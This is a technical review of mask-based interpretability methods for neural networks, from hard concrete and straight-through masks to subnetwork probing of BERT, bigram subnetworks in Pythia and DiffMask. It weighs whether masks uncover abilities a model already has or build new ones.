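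Binary masks reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In the example, deleting the weight of 0.8 would also give the right answer. Csordás and colleagues therefore tested whether masking changes what a network computes. They applied a trained mask to roughly half of the network and left the other half intact, reasoning that the two halves would stop working together if the masked half now computed something different. Accuracy fell only slightly in every case but one, which involved a network much larger than its task required. But they trained these masks on parts of the task that the network had already learned, so the result is less reassuring about BERT, which never learned to output part-of-speech tags.

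### The straight-through estimator

Csordás and colleagues also use random masks, but they round each one during training. From a learned number *l* and two draws of uniform noise, they compute

*s* = σ((*l* − log(log *U*₁/log *U*₂))/τ),

where τ is again a temperature. This is the Gumbel-sigmoid. The noise term looks different from the one in the hard concrete distribution but has the same distribution as log(*U*/(1 − *U*)). The mask value *b* is then 1 if *s* is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the weight stays with probability σ(*l*).

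Rounding brings back the original problem, because its gradient is zero. The straight-through estimator gets around this by using the rounded value when the model runs and the unrounded value when the program calculates gradients:

*b* = [1(*s* > 0.5) − *s*]_stop + *s*.

The term 1(*s* > 0.5) equals 1 if *s* > 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and "stop" means that the program treats the bracket as a constant when it computes the gradient. The two copies of *s* cancel in the value of *b*, but only the one outside the bracket contributes to the gradient. With *l* = 0, τ = 1 and the same noise as in the worked example, *s* is 0.3, so *b* is 0 and the model runs without the weight. The gradient for *l* is still computed as though the mask value had been 0.3.

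The model therefore never runs with a rescaled weight, and even an absent weight gets a signal from the loss. But the estimator ignores the rounding step and so gives biased gradients, which is why Louizos and colleagues rejected it. Csordás and colleagues answer that the errors can't accumulate, since any path through the network to a mask parameter passes through at most one rounding step. They also argue that the temperature hardly matters, because it only rescales the gradient and their optimiser corrects for scale. However, the slope of *s* is *s*(1 − *s*)/τ, and *s* itself depends on τ, so the temperature also affects which weights get a strong signal.

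### Continuous sparsification

Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, remove the randomness. Their mask value is σ(κ*s*), where *s* is learned and κ sets how steep the sigmoid is. Training starts at κ = 1 and raises it step by step to a final value κ_T:

κ_t = κ_T^(*t*/*T*),

where *t* is the current step and *T* the last one. With κ_T = 200, a weight whose *s* stays at 0.05 has a mask value of 0.51 at the start, 0.67 halfway through and 0.99995 at the end. At *s* = −0.05, the values are 0.49, 0.33 and 0.00005. Rounding at the end therefore changes almost nothing. The penalty is λ times the sum of the mask values, which becomes the L₀ penalty once they are all 0 or 1.

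Savarese and colleagues object to random masks because the same input can produce very different outputs from one step to the next, and because the network never trained with the mask that researchers use after training. Their own comparisons favour continuous sparsification, but they tested image classifiers whose weights could adapt to the mask. Frozen weights can't adapt, and with *s* near 0 the search begins by cutting every masked weight to about half its size.

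Still, the method has become common for frozen models. *Break It Down* (2023) uses it on several networks, including a small BERT, and *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) uses it on language models with up to a billion parameters. *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) offers it in a software library alongside hard concrete masks and magnitude pruning, a simple baseline that removes the smallest weights. Magnitude pruning is a useful comparison because it ignores the task, so in a frozen model it removes the same weights whether the researcher is looking for agreement or named entities.

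### Choosing what shares a mask

A mask value can apply to a single weight or to a group of weights. Cao and colleagues try nine levels of granularity on the 72 matrices they list for BERT, each 768 by 768. The coarsest level has one mask value per matrix, or 72 in total. Neuron masks have one value per column, or 55,296 in total, and masks over single weights have about 42 million values.

If the granularity is too coarse, the search can't separate a property from whatever else the same matrix does. A mask over whole matrices keeps all 768 columns of a matrix when only one is useful. Even neuron masks may be too coarse for some questions. Csordás and colleagues compare units to wires that carry signals, and point out that two functions can share a unit while using different weights to compute its value.

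If the mask is too fine-grained, the search fits millions of yes-or-no decisions to the labelled examples, which increases the risk of creating an ability instead of finding one already in the model.

Researchers must also decide which weights get a mask. Chang and Bergen exclude the embeddings and the normalisation parameters. *Break It Down* does not mask the bias terms and, for its four-layer BERT, tries masking the whole network, only the last two layers, or only the last layer. Any layer without masks stays in the subnetwork, even if the task does not require it.

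### Choosing where the masks start

Csordás and colleagues start each weight with a 0.9 probability of being kept, which corresponds to *l* ≈ 2.2. A much lower starting probability would break the model before the mask is trained. At 0.5, for example, about half the weights would be missing from the first step, and the gradients would be computed on a model that barely works.

Starting θ too high causes a different problem. With hard concrete masks at a location of 4 and a temperature of 2/3, clamping sets the mask value to exactly 1 in about 92% of draws, so the loss rarely affects θ. The penalty also has little effect, because the probability of a non-zero value is already 0.996 and changes very little when θ falls slightly. A weight can therefore be kept only because its θ barely moved from its starting value.

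Savarese and colleagues varied the starting value of *s* in continuous sparsification from −0.3 to 0.3 and found that it has a strong and consistent effect on how many weights remain. The final mask keeps the weights with positive *s*, and if a weight has little effect on the loss, its *s* may well keep the sign it started with. Two researchers who start from −0.05 and 0.05 could therefore report subnetworks of very different sizes from the same model.

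Cao and colleagues use a much higher learning rate for the masks (0.2) than for the classification head (0.00005). Their optimiser typically changes a number by about the learning rate at each step, so moving a location's number from 0 to −4 takes about 20 steps at the higher rate and 80,000 at the lower one.

### Setting the price of a weight

The penalty strength λ sets how useful a weight must be to be kept. Cao and colleagues average the penalty over all the masks, so with neuron masks and λ = 1, keeping one column adds a penalty of 1/55,296, or about 0.00002. If the search worked perfectly, a column would stay only if removing it raised the average loss by more than that. At λ = 125 the penalty per column is about 0.002, which is too high, since the score for named entities fell from 88 to 51.

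A penalty that is too low is harder to notice than one that is too high, because accuracy stays high while the subnetwork keeps weights that the task doesn't need. Csordás and colleagues warn that this can make two tasks appear to share more weights than they do, or hide a network's separate parts. They suggest training a mask on the full task first, raising the penalty until performance begins to drop, and then lowering it until the network is back to, say, 95% of its original performance. Chang and Bergen instead try eight values of λ, from 0 to 1,000, and report how well subnetworks of different sizes perform.

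Values of λ from different papers aren't directly comparable, because the 10⁻⁸ in *Break It Down* multiplies a sum over all the masks, while Chang and Bergen's λ multiplies an average. With 10 million masks, a λ of 10⁻⁸ on the sum is equivalent to a λ of 0.1 on the average.

Cao and colleagues also vary λ during training. It stays at 0 for the first quarter, rises steadily over the next half and remains at its maximum for the last quarter. This is probably because the classification head starts out untrained, so the loss doesn't yet show which weights are useful. A full penalty at that stage would remove useful and useless weights alike.

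### Rounding the mask at the end

Csordás and colleagues keep a weight if its final probability of staying is above 0.5. This rounding is safe when nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, as they usually were. It fails when several weights can replace each other. Suppose the model needs any one of ten interchangeable weights, and each has a probability of 0.3. At least one will be present in 97% of training steps, so the loss stays low, yet rounding removes all ten. In a similar case, an experiment on simple text commands used word embeddings much larger than the task required, and rounding removed the entire layer that read them. The researchers had to make the embeddings smaller.

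In continuous sparsification, if the final steepness of the sigmoid is too low, many mask values are still fractions, and rounding them changes the model that the search optimised. If the steepness is too high, the sigmoid becomes flat on both sides of zero early in training, so the gradients vanish and the mask stops changing. Savarese and colleagues recommend a final value of about 150 to 200.

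The rule for choosing among this many settings can influence the conclusion. *Break It Down* tried 24 combinations of learning rate, starting value and masked layers for every model and every subtask, which took about 2,448 hours of GPU time. Among the subnetworks with at least 90% accuracy, it selected the one whose removal did the most damage to its own subtask relative to another subtask. That rule favours the settings that make the model look most modular. Testing on separate data guards against selecting a combination that scored well by chance, but it can't show how modular the model would have looked under the other 23.

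## A probe that searches for a subnetwork

A classifier probe adds a new network on top of the model, and that network may learn the task by itself. Cao and colleagues designed the subnetwork probe to add as little as possible. It keeps BERT's pretrained weights fixed and searches for ones to switch off so that the rest of BERT performs a linguistic task. They argue that if the search succeeds, BERT probably already had the ability.

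The probe still needs one new part, a classification head, which Cao and colleagues attach to BERT's last layer. The two probes they compare are

subnetwork probe: head(BERT(*x*; φ ⊙ *Z*))

MLP probe: head(MLP(BERT(*x*; φ)))

where *x* is the sentence, φ stands for BERT's weights and *Z* is the mask, with values from the hard concrete distribution. The MLP probe leaves BERT whole and puts a hidden layer between BERT and the head. For the subnetwork probe, gradient descent trains the mask and the head together in 30 passes through the labelled sentences. It never changes φ.

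The tasks are part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing and named entity recognition. The head is a single linear layer for tagging and named entity recognition. For parsing, it is a larger component that scores every pair of words. Tagging and parsing use 12,541 English sentences for training and 2,002 for testing, while named entity recognition uses 13,862 and 3,235.

### Scores on trained and reset models

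Cao and colleagues ran both probes on trained BERT and on two reset models. One has random weights in its 12 layers but keeps the trained embedding matrix, and the other is random throughout. Besides probing, they fine-tuned each model, training all of its weights on the task. This indicates how much a model can learn from the labelled sentences. The scores are the percentage of correct tags, the percentage of words given the right partner and relation, and, for named entities, F1, which combines the share of names found with the share of guesses that were right.

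| Task | Method | Trained BERT | Layers reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Subnetwork | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| | MLP probe | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| | Fine-tuning | 95.69 | 86.47 | 84.42 |
| Dependencies | Subnetwork | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| | MLP probe | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| | Fine-tuning | 89.93 | 79.10 | 74.48 |
| Named entities | Subnetwork | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
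| | MLP probe | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |
| | Fine-tuning | 93.68 | 81.80 | 70.08 |

On trained BERT, the subnetwork probe beats the MLP probe on every task, by about 3 points for tagging and named entities and by 10 for parsing. Some of this lead may come from the subnetwork probe's access to earlier layers. The MLP probe uses only BERT's last layer, which may not be the best one for syntax. The subnetwork probe's mask can remove the matrices through which the top four layers write to the residual stream, so that the head in effect reads layer 8. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that access to the whole model is one source of their probe's strength. An MLP probe trained on each layer would have been a fairer comparison, but they don't report one.

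Cao and colleagues also claim that the subnetwork probe scores lower than the MLP probe on random models, which would make it less able to learn a task on its own. The table only partly supports this. Of the six comparisons on reset models, the subnetwork probe scores lower in three and higher in three. It scores higher on both reset models for tagging, and by 0.22 points for parsing with the layers reset. The only large difference is for named entities with everything reset, where the subnetwork probe scores 30.83 and the MLP probe 53.25. In the other two comparisons where the subnetwork probe scores lower, the differences are 1.26 and 2.97 points. Cao and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be noise.

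The result also depends on the penalty on kept weights. The table uses λ = 1. At λ = 25, the subnetwork probe scores lower in five of the six comparisons. On trained BERT, it still beats the MLP probe for tagging and parsing, but its score for named entities drops to 72.26, below the MLP probe's 84.80. At λ = 125, the subnetwork probe scores lower on trained BERT than on the model with random layers, by 1 point for tagging and 7 for named entities. Someone who used only that setting could conclude that pretraining the layers had removed information about names.

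A better argument for the method is that, at λ = 1, the gap in scores between trained and reset models is larger for the subnetwork probe than for the MLP probe in all six cases. For parsing with the layers reset, for instance, the gap is 32.55 points for the subnetwork probe and 22.56 for the MLP probe. The difference arises mostly because the subnetwork probe scores higher on the trained model.

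The two reset models also help separate the layers' contribution from that of the embeddings. For tagging, restoring the trained embeddings to a fully random model raises the subnetwork score by 16 points, and restoring the layers as well adds only 6 more. This is expected if most words usually have the same part of speech. "Cabinet" is a noun in nearly every sentence, so its embedding is enough to tag it. For parsing, restoring the embeddings adds 14 points and restoring the layers adds another 33, because no embedding encodes the fact that "cabinet" depends on "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The parsing result is therefore the best evidence in the table that pretraining put linguistic information into the layers.

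### Complexity in bits

A probe with more adjustable parameters can learn more by itself. To compare masks with MLPs, Cao and colleagues count the bits it would take to write down the parameters of each probe. A mask value is 0 or 1 and costs one bit, so the total is simply the number of masks. For the 72 matrices they list in BERT, five of their nine levels of granularity give these totals:

| Weights that share one mask | Masks per matrix | Bits in total |
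|---|---|---|
| A whole matrix (768 × 768) | 1 | 72 |
| 24 columns (768 × 24) | 32 | 2,304 |
| One column, or "neuron" (768 × 1) | 768 | 55,296 |
| 24 weights (24 × 1) | 24,576 | 1,769,472 |
| A single weight | 589,824 | 42,467,328 |

The last figure is probably half what it should be. Each BERT layer has six matrices, for a total of 72, but the two in the MLP block are four times as large as the other four. Accounting for this gives 84,934,656 weights. Chang and Bergen list the same number of masks for GPT-2 small, which has the same width and depth. The error makes little difference to the comparison because Cao and colleagues plot complexity on a logarithmic scale.

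The MLP probe computes ReLU(LayerNorm(*UV*ᵀ*x*)), where *x* is now BERT's vector for one word, LayerNorm rescales the numbers in a vector to a standard mean and spread, and *U* and *V* each have 768 rows and *r* columns. The probe therefore has 1,536*r* parameters, or 1,179,648 at full size (*r* = 768). Because the parameters are real numbers, the number of bits needed to encode them depends on the precision. Cao and colleagues plot a lower bound of one bit per parameter, which favors the MLP probe, and an upper bound of 32.

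They then plotted accuracy on trained BERT against complexity for nine sizes of each probe. The subnetwork probe was more accurate at every level of complexity, even with the generous bound for the MLP probe. For tagging and parsing, the subnetwork probe did well with only 72 bits, while the MLP probe's accuracy fell sharply at about 20,000 bits (*r* ≈ 13).

This comparison leaves out the head's parameters, although both probes train a head. If the tagger uses the 17 universal part-of-speech tags, its head contains 768 × 17 + 17 = 13,073 real numbers, far more than the 72 yes-or-no choices in the smallest mask. By this measure, a linear probe with no mask would have a complexity of zero bits. Cao and colleagues don't report that baseline, so it's hard to tell how much of the 72-bit result comes from choosing matrices and how much from the head.

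Shrinking the MLP also reduces the information its head receives. With *r* = 1, *V*ᵀ*x* is a single number, and LayerNorm removes its size and leaves only its sign. The head therefore receives one of only two vectors for any word, and can distinguish at most two tags. With the 72-bit mask, the head still receives 768 numbers for each word. So the curve measures both how much of BERT's output reaches the head and how much the probe could have learned.

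### Which layers the subnetworks use

A mask selects particular weights, so it also shows where in the model they are. For this analysis, Cao and colleagues looked for the smallest subnetworks that still worked by choosing, for each task, the highest penalty that kept the score within 10% of fine-tuning. They counted the surviving weights in the attention heads of each layer. The tagging subnetwork was concentrated in the lowest layers, the parsing subnetwork was higher, and the named-entity subnetwork was higher still. Tenney, Das and Pavlick had found the same order in 2019 by training classifiers on BERT's layers.

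In the reset model, whose layers were random, the surviving weights were spread evenly across the layers, so the order in trained BERT doesn't come from the search alone. But judging by the published scores, the rule for choosing penalties selects λ = 25 for tagging and parsing and λ = 5 for named entities, so the named-entity subnetwork was found with a much weaker penalty. A count of surviving weights also doesn't establish that BERT needs them for the task.

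These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. This BERT model has 110 million parameters, reads text in both directions and predates nearly every model in use today. The order of its layers may not carry over to other models, but we still need to ask whether a mask trained on those models finds an ability or creates one.

### Choosing weights as a way of learning

Training a mask can be about as effective as training the weights. In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Zhao, Lin and colleagues gave each weight in ten of BERT's twelve layers its own mask. They also masked an added classification layer with random weights, and didn't change any of the weights themselves. On part-of-speech tagging, both masking and fine-tuning scored 97.7%. On named-entity recognition, masking scored 94.5 and fine-tuning 94.6.

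The goal of this masking method was to save memory, since a mask takes about 3% of the space of a fine-tuned copy of the model. But its ability to match fine-tuning is a problem when it is used as a probe. Fine-tuning can teach a model a skill it didn't have before, so a probe that performs as well as fine-tuning needs other evidence that it only uncovers what is already there.

Zhao and colleagues' further tests suggest that masking changes what the model computes. In the top layer of unmasked BERT, sentences from positive and negative film reviews were mixed together. After masking, they formed two groups that a straight line could nearly separate. The researchers also blended the weights of a masked model with those of a fine-tuned one in different proportions. Accuracy stayed high throughout, so masking and fine-tuning had apparently arrived at closely related solutions.

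Masks can even produce abilities in untrained networks. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) froze small image classifiers at their random starting weights and trained only a mask. On handwritten digits, where guessing would score 10%, the best masks reached 95.3%, compared with 97.7% for ordinary training. Scaling up the remaining weights in each layer to make up for the missing ones raised the masks' score to 97.8%. On a harder set of small photographs, their deepest network reached 76.3% with this adjustment and 78.3% with ordinary training.

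Zhou and colleagues suggest that masking works as a crude form of training. If training would shrink a weight from 0.3 to 0.05, setting it to zero achieves nearly the same thing in one step. They tested this with masks that picked out for removal the weights that were closest to zero after training. If one of these weights had shrunk during training, they froze it at zero, and if it had grown, they froze it at its starting value. The resulting networks did at least as well as networks in which all the picked weights were set to zero, and better when the masks picked out many weights.

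In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) extended the result to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They kept about 20.6 million weights, 30% of those in a wide random network, and reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained network with 21.8 million weights.

They argue that large random networks should be expected to contain such subnetworks. If a given subnetwork is good enough with a tiny probability *q*, and there are *S* subnetworks, the chance that none of them is good enough is about

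(1 − *q*)^*S*.

With *q* at one in a billion and *S* at ten billion, this is about 0.00005, and a network with just forty weights has about a trillion subnetworks. The formula treats the subnetworks as independent, although they share weights, so this is only an intuitive argument. But the experiments fit it. Accuracy rose as the networks got wider, even when the mask kept the same number of weights. It was highest when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, the range with the most possible subnetworks.

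One reason to trust small subnetworks more than large ones is that the search has far fewer to choose from, and so far less room to build something new. There are about 2^55,288 ways to keep half of the 55,296 columns in Cao and colleagues' neuron mask, but only about 2^4,462 ways to keep 1% of them.

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, raise a related doubt about what a successful subnetwork shows. They fine-tuned BERT on nine language-understanding tasks and removed the least important attention heads and MLP blocks as long as performance stayed above 90% of the original. They then built a "bad" subnetwork from the removed parts, adding a random sample of the surviving ones to make it the same size as the subnetwork that was left. They restored the bad subnetwork's pretrained weights and fine-tuned it separately.

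The bad subnetworks scored 0.67 on average, compared with 0.42 for always guessing the most common answer. An older type of network trained for these tasks averaged 0.66, and a randomly initialised BERT cut to the same size averaged 0.52. Randomly chosen heads and MLP blocks mostly did as well as the selected ones. If nearly any half of BERT can support a task after some training, the success of one half isn't strong evidence that the knowledge was in that half rather than the other.

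The parallel with the subnetwork probe is imperfect because fine-tuning changes weights that Cao and colleagues keep frozen. Most of Prasanna and colleagues' subnetworks also contained more than half of the model, so the good and bad ones overlapped. When they removed individual weights instead of heads and blocks, the bad subnetworks averaged 0.51, slightly below the random BERT. "All tickets are winning" is therefore true of large pieces of BERT but not of arbitrary sets of weights.

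### How far the reset models answer the objection

*Break It Down* argues that if the same search works equally well on a random model, the subnetwork's behaviour has nothing to do with what the original model learned. Cao and colleagues' probe passes this test most clearly for parsing. The search finds a subnetwork that scores 86.86 in trained BERT and only 39.84 in a fully random one, so choosing columns and training a head can't explain the whole result. The probe also learns far less from scratch than fine-tuning, which reaches 74.48 on the same random model.

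However, the control only measures how well the search can learn from random weights. Pretrained weights contain useful features, which the search could combine into an ability that BERT never had. Fine-tuning also scores higher on pretrained BERT than on random BERT, by 15 points for parsing and 24 for named entities, even though it plainly teaches the model new things. A gap between the pretrained and random models therefore shows that pretraining helped, but not that it had already produced the whole ability.

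Cao and colleagues also ran the control only with neuron masks, while the striking results of Zhao, Zhou, Ramanujan and their colleagues all come from masks over single weights. The accuracy-complexity curve covers only trained BERT. A similar curve for the reset models would show whether the gap remains when the search involves 42 million decisions instead of 55,296.

A model with random weights can also be too weak a baseline. In Ramanujan and colleagues' experiments, the 73.3% came from weights that all had the same size within a layer and differed only in sign. With weights drawn from a normal distribution, the same network reached only 67.95%. A low score on a reset model may therefore partly reflect how its weights were reset. A stricter control would shuffle the trained weights within each matrix, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Prasanna and colleagues mention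 another study from 2020 in which BERT with shuffled weights did worse than the original but better than BERT with new random weights.

Another missing check is a control task in which each word has a random tag. Running it on trained BERT would show how well the search can memorise arbitrary labels when it has trained weights to choose from. Neither of the reset models can show this. The evidence from Cao and colleagues makes it likely that BERT's layers encode much of what parsing requires, but leaves open how much the mask itself contributed to the final score.

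### Subnetworks that generalize better than the whole model

*NeuroSurgeon*, the software library by Lepori and colleagues, implements the subnetwork probe. Later researchers have applied the method to different questions. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, used it to study whether a model can understand familiar words in an unfamiliar structure. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 80,000 artificial sentences to translate English into either Japanese or logical formulas. In the training sentences, a phrase like "on the table" could modify only a direct object, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". In the test sentences, such a phrase modified an indirect object ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or the subject ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

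They split these new sentences into two parts, trained a mask on one and tested it on the other. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct outputs on the new structures.

| Task and new structure | Whole model | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, indirect object | 47.0 | 91.4 |
| Translation, subject | 0.0 | 57.0 |
| Logical formulas, indirect object | 55.3 | 91.2 |
| Logical formulas, subject | 0.1 | 12.4 |

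Kumon and Yanaka conclude that part of the trained model implements an algorithm for the new structures. They cite the low complexity of subnetwork probing as a reason to think that the mask learns little by itself. But the objection that the mask learns the task is strongest here, because the whole model correctly translated none of the sentences with a modified subject, and the mask that raised this to 57% had been trained on thousands of such sentences. The masks also kept roughly 50–70% of the weights in most layers, which is within the range where Ramanujan and colleagues got their best results from random networks. Kumon and Yanaka don't report a search on a reset model.

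Kumon and Yanaka's controls instead test whether the subnetworks rely on syntax. They used LEACE, a method that removes the information a linear classifier could use to read a property from the activations. Removing all the information about where phrases begin and end reduced the subnetworks' accuracy on the new structures to almost zero. But removing only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects reduced accuracy much less in the subnetworks for that structure. Kumon and Yanaka infer that these subnetworks partly use a shortcut that doesn't follow the rules of composition.

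To check that LEACE hadn't damaged the other information in the model's activations, they trained a linear classifier to translate individual words from them. For the whole translation model, the classifier got all the main words of a sentence right 90.1% of the time before they removed the phrase information and 88.8% afterwards. The check that the syntax was gone is weaker. A new classifier could almost never recover the syntactic labels of every word in a sentence, but it could fail this test while still getting most of the labels right.

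The mask may have introduced the shortcut, but Kumon and Yanaka think the model more likely learned it early in training, because accuracy with certain syntactic information removed barely changed after the first 200 of 500 passes through the data. In translation, the subnetworks' ordinary accuracy on indirect objects kept improving until the end of training. Because the search used the same sentences each time, this improvement is evidence that the trained weights matter. But better weights would also help a search that builds something new. Training the mask only on the original structures and testing it on the new ones would be more convincing, because then neither the model nor the mask would have seen the answer.

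### Subnetworks that predict from one word

Chang and Bergen's *Bigram Subnetworks* has the most informative controls of these studies. A bigram prediction uses only the current token to predict the next one. After "The keys to the cabinet", it would depend on "cabinet" alone, so it could make the verb agree with "keys" only by luck. Bigram prediction is much simpler than parsing, but it is useful for testing the method because anyone can calculate the correct probabilities by counting pairs of words.

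Chang and Bergen also don't use a classification head. Their search adjusts the mask so that the masked model's own next-token probabilities come close to the bigram probabilities. They measure success by the correlation between the two sets of surprisals, a token's surprisal being the negative logarithm of its probability. In Pythia 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, the whole model's correlation with bigrams is 0.632, since it also uses the rest of the sentence. The best subnetwork reaches 0.987. A subnetwork with about 1.4 million weights, 0.17% of those outside the embeddings, reaches 0.959.

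They then repeated the search on random models. The table gives the results with no penalty on kept weights.

| Model | Trained | Random layers, trained embeddings | Everything random | Trained embeddings, layers masked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.787 | 0.305 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.987 | 0.986 | 0.896 | 0.628 |
| GPT-2 small (retrained copy) | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.759 | 0.680 |

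Random layers are almost as good as trained ones when the model keeps its trained embeddings. The last column shows that the embeddings don't produce the predictions by themselves, but a mask can apparently build the missing step from random weights. Finding a bigram subnetwork in a trained model is therefore no evidence that its layers had learned bigrams. If Chang and Bergen had tested only fully random models, the drop from 0.987 to 0.896 in Pythia 1B would have looked like an effect of randomizing the layers.

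The result may still be different for sparse subnetworks. Without a penalty, the search has the most freedom, and the masks keep about half of the weights. A random model with trained embeddings might do much worse if the mask could keep only 0.17% of its weights. Chang and Bergen don't report that comparison. They ran searches with several penalties on copies of the model saved during pretraining, and used the results to estimate the correlation at given subnetwork sizes. The estimates were lower for the model before pretraining, but its embeddings were random too.

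The location of the subnetwork isn't decisive evidence either, because its weights can be concentrated in one layer without any learned knowledge there. The largest share of them is in the first layer's MLP block, both in trained models and before training has begun. Chang and Bergen suggest that the concentration before training may come from the architecture and the loss, perhaps because the gradients are larger in early layers. This is less of a concern for Cao and colleagues' finding about BERT, because their subnetworks in random layers were evenly spread.

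Chang and Bergen acknowledge that their search might be considered too strong a probe, and they rely on other evidence that the weights matter in the trained model. They trained a second mask to preserve the model's ordinary predictions with as few weights as possible. In Pythia 1B, this mask kept under 1% of the weights but included 38% of the bigram subnetwork, 15.3 times the overlap expected from choosing weights at random within the same parts of the model. The second search did not use the bigram probabilities, so the overlap is harder to explain as an artifact of the bigram search. Removing the bigram subnetwork also damaged the model's predictions far more than removing an equal number of random weights.

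Chang and Bergen don't claim that the whole model produces bigram predictions as an intermediate step, because the overlap doesn't prove it. The second search may arrive at bigrams because predicting from the current word is an efficient way to keep the loss down when very few weights can remain.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) also drops the head from the subnetwork probe. Its version evaluates a mask by the model's own output, so no extra layer can learn the task. It applies the mask to activations instead of weights. A mask value of 0 replaces a component's output with its output on a different, corrupted input.

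## Masking inputs and activations instead of weights

A mask over weights is the same for every sentence, but a mask over words or activations can change from one sentence to the next. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", it could keep "keys" and drop "cabinet", which would suggest that the model chooses "are" by looking at the right noun. DiffMask, which De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues introduced in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), trains a small network to produce a mask for any input. It works as follows:

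1. Run the trained model on a text and save its output *y* and the hidden states of every layer.
2. At each layer up to a chosen depth ℓ, a small classifier reads a token's hidden state and its original embedding, and votes to keep the token (1) or drop it (0).
3. Multiply the token's votes to get its mask value *z*ᵢ, so that a single vote of 0 is enough to drop it.
4. Replace the embedding *x*ᵢ of each dropped token with a learned vector *b*: *x̂*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + (1 − *z*ᵢ)*b*.
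5. Run the model again on the altered text and compare the new output *ŷ* with *y*.

Gradient descent trains the classifiers and *b*, and leaves the model's own weights alone. The goal is to

minimise Σₓ Σᵢ 1(*z*ᵢ ≠ 0), subject to *D*(*y* ‖ *ŷ*) ≤ δ for every text *x*,

where the double sum counts the tokens that remain, *D* measures how far apart the two outputs are, and δ is the largest difference allowed. The votes follow the hard concrete distribution, which gives the count a usable gradient. Since gradient descent can't enforce the limit exactly, De Cao and colleagues turn it into a penalty:

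max over λ ≥ 0, min over ψ and *b*, of Σₓ [Σᵢ 1(*z*ᵢ ≠ 0) + λ(*D*(*y* ‖ *ŷ*) − δ)],

where ψ stands for the parameters of the classifiers. While the outputs differ by more than δ, λ rises and makes the difference more expensive. When they differ by less, λ falls and the classifiers can drop more tokens. In the subnetwork probe, by contrast, λ is the price of keeping a weight, and the researcher has to choose it.

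The researcher still has to choose δ, and the published values are fairly loose. For sentiment, *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and δ is 0.5. If the model was originally certain of its answer, *D* is −log of the answer's probability after masking, so that probability can fall to *e*^(−0.5), or about 0.61. For question answering, δ is 1, so it can fall to about 0.37.

A second version of DiffMask masks hidden states. The classifier at layer ℓ reads only that layer's states and replaces some of them with a vector learned for the layer, and the model then recomputes everything above it. Masking inputs shows which words the model needs, while masking hidden states shows which positions hold the information it needs at a given depth. These positions can differ from those of the words themselves, because attention may already have copied the information from "keys" to another position.

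### Hindsight bias

Exact erasure is a more direct way to find the important words. It searches for the smallest set of tokens that leaves the model's answer unchanged. The search is slow, and it can mislead because the model may have used a token to reach its answer even if the token can be removed without changing that answer. De Cao and colleagues call this problem hindsight bias.

Exact erasure can discard inputs that a model uses. For example, a small network receives a sequence of up to ten digits and a pair such as 8 and 1, and decides whether the sequence contains more 8s than 1s. It gets more than 99% of new sequences right, which it couldn't do without counting both digits. But for a sequence like 8 1 8 3 8, exact erasure keeps one 8 and discards the rest, because a single 8 also gives the answer "yes".

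De Cao and colleagues built this network so they would know the correct explanation. Its first layer combines each digit with the pair, one position at a time, and its second layer reads the results in order. In the first layer's activations, digits that belonged to the pair were cleanly separated from the others. The first layer must therefore filter the digits and the second must count them, so a correct explanation should give equal importance to the hidden states of every 8 and every 1, and none to the rest. De Cao and colleagues measured each method's distance from this explanation with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to about 0.69. Exact erasure scored 0.27, three other methods scored between 0.18 and 0.27, and DiffMask scored 0.00.

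When DiffMask masked the inputs using only the embeddings, it couldn't drop any of them, because a digit's embedding doesn't indicate which pair the question is about. Using the first layer's activations, it dropped everything except the 8s and 1s. The classifier reads one position at a time, so it can't detect whether other 8s make a given 8 redundant.

That protection is probably weaker in BERT's upper layers, where a token's hidden state can contain information about the whole text, including the answer the model is about to give. A classifier could in principle use this information to keep just enough words to reproduce the answer, which would again be hindsight bias. DiffMask's choices of what to drop are therefore more informative when they are based on early layers than on the final ones.

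A similar problem affects systems that train one network to select words and another to make predictions from them. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) calls these joint amortized explanation methods. As *Hide&amp;Seek* (2026) explains, the selector can encode the label in the mask. It might keep the first word of every positive review and the second word of every negative one, and the predictor could learn to read the label from the kept word's position. DiffMask's model is frozen, so it can't learn such a code, but the classifiers can still exploit any odd responses the model already has.

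De Cao and colleagues made another comparison with exact erasure to check how well gradient descent searches for masks. They trained a small recurrent network to classify the sentiment of film reviews and fitted a separate mask to each sentence of up to 25 words, without the classifiers. This makes the problem the same as erasure, so matching erasure counts as success here. The masks were optimal for 33% of the sentences, compared with 9% for REINFORCE, an older method that estimates gradients from randomly sampled masks.

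### Sentiment and question answering

De Cao and colleagues then applied the full method to a 12-layer BERT model that they had fine-tuned for sentiment. Masking 46.3% of the input tokens changed its F1 score from 37.9% to 38.3%, and masking 67.6% of the hidden states changed it to 38.9%. The masked model performed about as well as the original, though the original wasn't very accurate. The masks were also stable, with the scores from five runs with different random seeds having a standard deviation of 0.05 for inputs and 0.03 for hidden states.

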